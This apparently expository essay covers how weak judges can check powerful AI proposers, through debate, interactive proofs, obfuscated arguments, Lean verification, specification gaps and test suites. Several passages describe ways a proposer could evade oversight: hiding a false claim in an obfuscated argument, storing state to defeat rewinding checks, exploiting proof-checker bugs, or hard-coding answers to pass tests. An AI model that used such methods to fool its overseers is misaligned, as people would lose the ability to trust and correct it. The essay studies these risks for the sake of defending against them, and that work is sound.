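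This means judging the proposer where people cannot judge the proposals, which again raises Socrates' question about telling a doctor from a pretender. Good reasoning may be easier to recognise than a correct conclusion, but a pretender will imitate it, and success on tasks people can check may not carry over to tasks they cannot. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the more limited recommendation of starting with alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, then using the results to help with the more conceptual work.

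### How often the judge knows what to look for

Wentworth and Christiano had argued about alignment proposals before, in the 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth argued there that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a human judge would actually be good, because being good is a demanding condition beyond looking good. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up figures. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising after a month's review and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct, a promising proposal chosen at random has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. If five years of review cut the number that look promising to 2¹⁵⁰, the chance would still be at most one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

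Christiano objected that the same calculation would lead us to reject almost everything people write. Nobody chooses proposals at random, and he thinks it is more informative to imagine giving the work to a person without a conscience. Such a person could easily fool a judge with little time. But if the judge took longer and well-informed critics pointed out the flaws, doing good work would soon become easier than faking it. Wentworth replied that human authors can see how they arrived at their ideas, which gives them evidence that someone reading an AI system's proposal lacks.

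Wentworth and Christiano agreed that they disagree on one point. Wentworth argues that better judging hardly helps until it is nearly perfect, which Christiano finds obviously wrong. Leike took a position between them. Leike thinks people by themselves will probably accept some bad proposals, even if they reject many good ones to be safe, but people with AI assistants may still be better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

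Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked in cryptography, argued from the history of that field that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily. Christiano replied that good ciphers are still easier to recognise than to invent, and that many of the failures Dai had in mind came from fairly obvious gaps. Dai guessed in response that designing AES, a widely used method of encryption, took perhaps 10% of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the kinds of attack a cipher has to withstand. Nobody knows every possible attack, so it is still not certain that AES is secure.

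Both could be right, because Christiano describes judges who already know about the attacks, while Dai counts the effort of finding out about them. Once judges know what to look for, they can ask the right question, send back an unclear answer and follow a critic's explanation, but until then they may approve a plan without ever raising the point on which it fails. For example, a patient may ask about pain and infection, but not about what the artificial joint will release into the blood.

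The two views therefore differ mainly on how often the judge, or a critic who helps, knows what to look for. Christiano thinks they usually do in research and technology, while Wentworth thinks they rarely do, even when the judge is just buying a chair. Wentworth adds that with advanced AI, even rare gaps in the judge's knowledge could be dangerous. If people's survival depends on a system having one property they cannot check, checking everything else will not make the system safe to approve.

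## The view that the right procedure lets a weak judge check a strong proposer

A judge who does not know what to look for can still pick questions at random, or bring in a second expert to challenge the first. Computer scientists have studied procedures like these since the 1980s and proved that some of them let a weak judge check claims that the judge would take far too long to verify alone. If the same held for policy, a minister would need a good procedure more than knowledge of the subject. But the proofs rest on assumptions, and how much a procedure helps depends on what the proposer is claiming.

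### Claims about one case, every case and every reply

Claims in NP, such as "this timetable costs at most £1 million", are the easiest to check because the proposer can supply a short certificate.

"We left out nothing better" and "this plan hides no harm" are claims about every case. They have the form

for every y, M(x, y) accepts.

Here x is the plan, y is a rival plan or a set of circumstances, and M is a fast program that checks one case. Computer scientists call this class co-NP. Every "no" answer has a short certificate, because one cheaper rival or one harmful set of circumstances is enough to prove it, but a "yes" answer usually has no certificate that short. For example, 30 yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion, and showing that a plan is safe in one combination is little evidence that it is safe in the others. Some "yes" answers do have short certificates,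 such as those for prime numbers, but most experts believe that many co-NP claims have none.

"This works whatever the opponent does" is a claim about moves and replies. It says that we have a first move a₁ such that, for every reply b₁, we have a second move a₂, and so on until the plan succeeds:

there is an a₁ such that for every b₁ there is an a₂ such that for every b₂ … H(x, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) accepts.

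The program H takes the finished sequence of moves and determines who won. Claims of this form belong to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP. One winning sequence of moves proves little, because the opponent might have played better. With ten options at each of ten moves, there are ten billion sequences.

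Strategic plans mostly depend on the second and third forms of claim. Someone approving a deterrence plan wants to know whether the rival can counter it, and a legislature voting on a pension reform wants to know whether some combination of rules leaves anyone destitute. Showing one scenario in which the plan works does not settle either question. Unlike in these definitions, nobody in real policy has a complete list of the rival's moves or a program H that decides who won.

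### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard definition, which has two guarantees:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than a small probability δ, whatever the prover does.

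Completeness limits how often the verifier rejects true claims, and soundness limits how often it accepts false ones. The verifier is protected from being fooled because the prover cannot know the questions in advance, as with the conference organiser who picks a requirement at random.

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 is a simple example of random checking. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a great deal of arithmetic. Suppose the prover says that the product of matrices A and B is C. In each round the verifier does the following:

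1. Choose a column t of random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t, and reject the claim if the two answers differ.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover gives 51 instead of 50. There are four possible columns t:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
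|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

The wrong product passes a round half the time, and no wrong product can pass more often, however large the matrices are. Suppose C is wrong in column k of some row. With the other entries of t fixed, switching the k-th from 0 to 1 changes the error in that row by a non-zero amount, so the error can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

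For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds' check takes three million, so 20 rounds take 60 million. The saving grows with the size of the matrices.

The verifier can check the claim that C is correct without checking each of its million entries separately. Multiplying by t mixes the entries together, so a single wrong entry makes at least half of the possible checks fail. In the early 1990s, Adi Shamir used more elaborate algebra to prove that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of any true PSPACE claim, including "this works whatever the opponent does". The proof turns the claim into a statement about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will probably reveal a false statement.

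### Debate

The verifier can also set two powerful parties against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. In their zero-sum game, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true, useful information.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of the passport or heard of the express service, but could follow each point once a debater made it. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and prices, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

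Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can reduce a large claim to a small one. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her numbers must add up, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to the second half. Alice splits that into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She then claims one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. Bob picks 15 to 16, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check the sums and see that 15 is 3 times 5. For numbers up to a million, 20 splits are enough.

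Ideal debate can settle any question in PSPACE because it has the same structure as a PSPACE claim. Alice chooses the moves a₁, a₂ and so on, Bob chooses the replies, and the judge runs H on the finished sequence. If the claim is true, Alice has a winning answer to everything Bob can say; otherwise, Bob has one to everything she can say. When both play perfectly, the debater who is right therefore wins, and the judge looks at only one of the billions of possible sequences. A novice can judge a game of Go between two masters in the same way, by checking that the moves are legal and counting the score.

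Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can settle whether that holds in a particular setting. They also doubt whether people are good enough judges, because people tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. In addition, many real conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, so refuting one of them may not change the answer. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

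Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and proper incentives, and that one of them has to be truthful. A veto holder may find these conditions hard to meet. If one ministry has all the intelligence about a rival state, an outside critic cannot refute its claims. Two advisers who both gain from approval may not try to refute each other.

### Obfuscated arguments

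Perfect play also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false part. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up unprompted in debates between people.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly establish with the Miller–Rabin test that it is not prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice argues that it is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into ten intervals and stating, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which, and he loses if he challenges a true one. If the number were 8,633, he could find the factor 89 and challenge the statement about the interval containing it, but no known method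 is fast enough for a number as large as Alice's.

A policy proposal could have the same problem without any dishonesty. An economist may be sure from past experience that a forecast of 6% annual growth for 20 years is wrong, yet be unable to say which of its 300 assumptions is at fault.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, this means documenting how and why every part works, which removes much of debate's appeal.

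Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is, and Alice's first reward is larger on average the more probable Bob thinks it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
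3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, and that each of Alice's ten statements is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice has to find one that is wrong to win points. If she picks a statement at random and says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. She therefore gains nothing on average, and Bob wins if neither side can find the flaw.

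Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from winning, using computing power not too much greater than the prover's. But an estimator can also defeat some true claims by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if making each part wrong with probability at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε.

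Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. But if a plan works only when all of its 100 parts work, like the product with 100 workers in Wentworth's example, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of failure in each part can add up to certain failure.

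When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the judge rejects it, which does harm if the status quo is bad. The theorem also covers only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a person could check in full, given enough time and human judgments. This excludes many of the game-like claims that ideal debate can settle. Alice can also use only a few subclaims at each step, because the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

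AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists further problems for researchers. One is how to bring back the counterarguments of ordinary debate, which the new rules drop. Another is that an honest prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue.

The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three other computer scientists found and corrected it, then joined as authors. As with Kempe's proof, experts made a mistake that other experts could find, and in this case they could also fix it.

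### When some steps are human judgments

Freivalds' check works on numbers, but a check on policy will include questions that only a person or an experiment can answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a person has to judge whether each passage is correct. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds a physician's opinion on medical records and a laboratory test of a new drug. Theorists call such a source of answers an oracle, meaning that anyone can put questions to it but nobody can see how it works.

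Shamir's result fails when a claim depends on an oracle. The proof replaces "true" and "false" with 1 and 0, then evaluates the formula at other numbers, such as 7. A physician acting as the oracle can judge whether a patient is fit to work when the value for "fever" is 1 or 0, but not when it is 7. Debate avoids this problem because the debaters only make moves and the judge consults the oracle at the end. Researchers who want to use interactive proofs for AI safety therefore look for results that hold for any oracle.

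With a single prover, no such result holds for all computations. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove this for an oracle that gives random but fixed answers. For some computations of t steps, the number of questions the verifier must ask the oracle does not become a vanishing share of t as t grows. Neither allowing many rounds of discussion with the prover nor assuming that a cheating prover has limited computing power changes this.

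The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that the verifier has to check every answer if the conclusion depends on all of them being right and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. For example, if a contract of 1,000 passages is acceptable only when every passage is, someone has to read roughly 1,000 passages. Human judgments are less random than this, since a lawyer who finds one clause fair will probably say the same of a nearly identical one. The result rules out a shortcut that would work for every kind of judgment, but it does not show that checking a particular contract must be slow.

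Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their procedures, the check has three steps:

1. The prover does the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short code that fixes this record, so that the prover cannot change it later.
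2. The prover shows by cryptographic means that the conclusion follows from the recorded answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries of the record at random, puts those questions to the oracle, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, since otherwise robustness would have kept the conclusion correct. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss every wrong answer is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 1/e², or about 13.5%. For ε = 10%, this takes 20 checks, however long the record is.

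### What random checks catch

The same arithmetic shows when a veto holder can rely on spot checks. Suppose a plan has to meet 200 requirements, and the veto holder makes 20 checks, each on a requirement picked at random from the full list, so the same one can come up twice. If the plan violates a fraction v of the requirements, it passes all 20 checks with probability (1 − v)²⁰.

| Requirements violated | Chance of passing 20 checks | Checks needed to cut this below 5% |
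|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 12% | 29 |
| 10 (5%) | 36% | 59 |
| 2 (1%) | 82% | 299 |
| 1 (0.5%) | 90% | 598 |

A plan that violates 10% of its requirements gets through only 12% of the time, but a plan with one fatal violation gets through 90% of the time. Checking all 200 requirements once would be a quicker way to find that violation. Spot checks are good at catching widespread violations, such as invented invoices throughout a budget, but they usually miss a single clause that lets a contractor leave with the money.

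Chen and colleagues suggest making many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but it does less against a single fatal violation. If the veto holder asks several people about each of the 200 requirements, a prover who needs to misreport only one requirement has to falsify just over half of the answers about it, which is about 0.25% of all the answers, however many people are asked about each requirement.

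The veto holder can instead insist on plans with some slack. A board can refuse a merger that pays off only if all 40 forecasts come true, and approve one that still pays off if four of them fail. Some plans cannot have much slack, though. A deterrent with one exploitable weakness may fail completely, because the rival will look for that weakness rather than attack at random.

Researchers are also reducing the work that checking takes. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier asks an AI system a question, restores the system to a saved state, and then asks the next question. The system cannot remember the earlier questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. In a test on robust computations that made up to 67 million calls to an oracle, the verifier typically needed about 76 calls, with less than one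 chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore, and the method cannot be used on human proposers because their memories cannot be reset.

Chiesa and colleagues describe another way around the impossibility, in which the oracle digitally signs each answer. A laboratory would sign its test results, and a physician would sign each judgment. The verifier can then check that the answers are genuine without querying the oracle again, and the computation does not have to be robust. This works only if people trust the signer, so part of the veto holder's problem becomes choosing a trustworthy laboratory.

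They also prove that, without signatures, there is no general way to check such claims while keeping the underlying data secret. For example, if a company claims that a molecule passes every safety test, the verifier cannot ask about a test result without learning which molecule it is. A committee approving a secret military plan could face the same difficulty, since checking the plan may mean seeing the intelligence behind it.

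### Judges who make mistakes

These results treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition and assume that the verifier carries out each check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues drop the second assumption. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the judge does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

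1 − c(1 − q).

For Freivalds' check, q is 1/2. If the judge gets 90% of the checks right, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 0.55, and passes 20 with probability at most about 1 in 156,000. But if every error by the judge makes a true claim fail, a true claim passes all 20 checks only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time.

Both error rates can be low only if the review is neither too short nor too long. In the earlier matrix example, the aim was to keep false acceptance below 5% and false rejection below 10%. The calculation guarantees both only with five checks. With four, the upper bound on false acceptance rises to 6.5%, and with six, the calculation no longer guarantees that false rejection stays below 10%.

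Sometimes no number of checks is enough. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly. To keep the chance of accepting a schedule with one clash below 5%, the organiser must accept only schedules that pass 332 random checks. The method then gives almost no guarantee that a sound schedule will be accepted, because the organiser will almost certainly make at least one mistake. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better, although the organiser could still miss a clash.

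Judges can also follow up on whatever looks suspicious without losing the guarantee if they reserve a fixed share of their questions for random checks and write the list of requirements before the discussion, so that the proposer cannot steer them away from anything. The guarantee counts only the random questions. If these are a fifth of the total, the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks. The follow-up questions may well find a clash much sooner, but nobody can prove that they will.

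### What the judge has to be able to describe

The judge has to know what counts as success to use any of these procedures. Freivalds' verifier could multiply the matrices with enough time, and the conference organiser can write down every requirement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the power to carry it out. They leave open whether any procedure would work for a task that people cannot describe. Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes contested judgments and questions of preference. They also point out that the guarantee applies to the claim as the judge wrote it, which may differ from the claim the judge cares about.

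Wentworth's objection that judges often do not know what to look for applies here too. If the hip patient's list of questions leaves out what the joint releases into the blood, no number of random checks from that list will cover it.

Debate is less limited in this respect, because the opponent can mention something the judge had not thought of, as Alice did with the passport. The judge still has to recognise that it matters. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate that narrows a proof thousands of pages long to a single logical step. A judge might be able to check that step without understanding the words in it, just as anyone can see that if all blips are blops and this is a blip, then it is a blop. But much expert reasoning relies on concepts that people cannot reduce to rules, and it is unclear how a debater could convince someone who lacks those concepts.

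Every procedure also needs a final question that somebody can answer. The prime-counting debate comes down to whether 15 is prime, and the holiday debate to how long it takes to get a passport. A debate about a defence plan might come down to whether the rival's leaders would back down in a crisis that has not happened. The procedure would then have made the disagreement much smaller and clearer, but nobody could say which side is right.

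## Whether a passed proof or test shows that the proposal does what was wanted

In mathematics and programming, people can often reduce a disagreement to a question that a machine can answer, such as whether one line of a proof follows from the lines before it. A weak judge should therefore be most likely to succeed in checking a strong proposer in these fields. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs far longer than anyone could read, and checking programs confirmed them.

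A proof or test only checks a proposal against a written standard, which may not match what the veto holder wanted. If there is a mismatch, called the specification gap, a proposal can pass every check and still be wrong.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof is one that has been checked completely, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could do this by hand in theory, but they generally use a computer because there are so many steps. The largest results of 2026 used a program called Lean. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, including all the small steps that a printed proof would leave to the reader.

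A small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether the proof is valid, accepting a step only if one of a fixed set of rules allows it. Suppose the author has already proved that no even number greater than 2 is prime, that 8,634 is even, and that 8,634 is greater than 2. One rule lets the author apply a statement about all numbers to a particular number, so the kernel accepts that 8,634 is not prime. If the author had not proved that 8,634 is greater than 2, the kernel would reject the step, however obvious the missing fact is.

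Lean's kernel checks proofs it could never have found, and its result doesn't depend on whether the author is honest. People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms (the statements that Lean accepts without proof) and the wording of the theorem.

Some people began to worry about Lean's kernel in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that a short spike of bugs turned up in the kernel and in other checkers. People also wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Lean's developers encouraged more people to write independent checkers, since two programs written separately are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36 of these checkers. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never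 accepts a proof of a false statement.

Con-leche soon had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to check. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. It was found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. The code was 17 million lines long. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

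The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
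3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Machines can do nearly all the work for the last three. The first needs mathematicians, but they only have to read a short statement and the definitions it uses. People other than the proposer wrote the statement, so the proposer could not shape it to suit the proof.

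### Fermat, finite simple groups and VP ≠ VNP

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The published proof is 129 pages long.

In 2026 Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a version of the proof that Lean could check. The agents finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People gave no mathematical guidance except an occasional instruction about what to do next. A comparison tool confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

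Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that Claude's result shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, but a machine can now confirm an argument that took specialists months to review.

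Machine checking also exposed errors that specialists had missed. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

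Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean over 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, but 34 deviations from it were noteworthy. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces it to a proof John Walter published in 1986, in which a key claim fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom's system and two group theorists closed the gap by proving a new theorem.

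The error in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for 11 years and the one in Walter's for 40, although both theorems were true. This supports Wentworth's point that experts overlook flaws without knowing it. A machine that checks every step does not overlook them in the same way.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, is much shorter. Gil (2026) explains the result in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* with two calculations on a square grid of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For the grid with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 1·(45 + 48) + 2·(36 + 42) + 3·(32 + 35) = 450. Fast methods exist for calculating determinants of large grids, but the theorem implies that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate permanents in a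 polynomial number of steps.

Nobody could prove VP ≠ VNP by trying methods one after another, because there are infinitely many. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the formal proof is about 73,000 lines long and accompanies a 70-page paper that credits only Claude. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

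These results are encouraging for a weak veto holder. "No other group exists" and "no fast method exists" are the hardest kind of claim to certify, yet step-by-step checking of the kind a laptop can do was enough for both. The certificate can be enormous if a machine checks it. But somebody still has to find a proof, and Lean's language has to be able to express the claim exactly.

### When the checked statement is the wrong one

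A small slip in the statement can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose an author means to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but writes "for every whole number n with n > 2 and n < 3". No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines that shows nothing about Fermat's equation. The mistake is easy to spot here, but it is harder to see when it depends on a definition several files away.

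A more ordinary mismatch occurred when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, warns against assuming that a paper is right because it comes with Lean code. In a passage that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

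OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, although a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. Finding the mismatch takes much less work than checking the proof, but it takes someone who can read both the paper and the code. A minister who receives a "verified" plan also has to find out exactly which claim was verified. Wentworth's buyer had the same problem with the proof about the refrigerator.

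### The dispute over libcrux

Programmers can also write a specification, a mathematical description of what a program should do, and prove that the program matches it for every input. This is common in cryptography, where a single mistake can expose users' messages.

In February 2026, a dispute arose between the company CE Labs and the security firm Symbolic Software over CE Labs' cryptographic library, libcrux. Symbolic Software had published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, Symbolic Software's account of the dispute, quotes CE Labs as replying that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". CE Labs placed one of the vulnerabilities in a fallback for particular kinds of computer and another in an unverified wrapper around verified code. On this view, the proofs had held and the problems were in the unproved parts.

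Symbolic Software says that CE Labs blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, then adopted the fixes four days later. Symbolic Software then examined the verified parts and reported three faults in them.

The first concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers into d bits, and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number y, a program has to multiply it by 3,329, divide by 2^d and round to the nearest whole number. It can do this by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder:

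(3,329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). That number is correct for the compression step, which divides by 3,329, and the author had apparently used it for both steps. When d is 4 and y is 1, the correct answer is 3,337/16, which rounds down to 208. The specification gives 4,993/16, which rounds down to 312.

The second fault was a missing conversion in the specification for encryption, which meant that it added numbers in two different representations, like adding metres to feet. In both cases the program was correct and the specification was wrong. The third fault was in a proof, which contained the false claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

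Nobody had noticed because the software that builds libcrux accepted these parts of the proof without checking them. It skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on the full check. CE Labs' documentation still listed the file containing the false step as fully verified.

None of the three faults is an error in the running program, so they do not refute CE Labs' statement if "code" means only that program. But a customer would take "verified" to mean that somebody had checked the proofs and that the standard used was the right one, and neither was true here. Symbolic Software also makes a mistake in its post, claiming that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input for five values of d, including 11. When d is 11, both formulas turn 0 into 0. Anyone can confirm this with a line of arithmetic, and it does not change the post's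 main finding.

Running the full check would probably have exposed the wrong specifications, because a correct program cannot match an incorrect description. Such a false rejection is useful, since somebody has to find out why a good program failed. A program that contains the same mistake as its specification is dangerous because it passes. This is more likely when the same person or AI system writes both, so a veto holder has good reason to get the specification from somebody other than the proposer.

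### Correct papers that nobody can explain

A theorem can also be correct, and match its formal statement exactly, without giving people what they wanted from it. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in 2016 and had hoped to return to the stronger one, but an OpenAI model proved it first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because it comes with a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it and finds the accompanying reasoning document opaque. Lance Fortnow observed on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people can follow.

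STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI tools. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that these tools make it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers fear that they will be flooded with papers and that authors giving talks will be unable to answer basic questions. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

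Under the new rules, nobody may appear on more than five submissions, the submissions are public, and the authors are named. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but every paper needs a video in which a human author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits.

The programme committee, a veto holder, found a specification gap in its own process. It wanted correct new results from people who could discuss them, and a correct paper used to be good evidence of both. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes the same change in university mathematics, where a correct answer used to be evidence that the student understood the method. The video checks understanding more directly, but it is a much weaker test than Lean because an author can rehearse a talk and only an expert can tell whether the explanation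 goes deep enough.

Some mathematicians want formalisation to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into a form that machines can check, but warn that rushing it is likely to do lasting damage.

### What a test suite samples

Most programs have not been proved correct. Programmers test them instead, by running them on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Passing a collection of these tests, called a test suite, shows that the program is right on those inputs.

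A test suite can rarely cover every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Random sampling helps in the same way as the spot checks on a plan. If a program passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary use, the veto holder can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such inputs. But passing gives little evidence about rare inputs, such as a hiring date of 29 February or one an attacker chooses deliberately. Programmers also usually choose their tests by hand, so the suite tends to miss cases they did not think of.

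A proposer that knows the tests can also write a program that passes only because it returns stored answers. Even a program that computes its answers and passes every test may be badly organised, lack documentation or break something elsewhere in the project.

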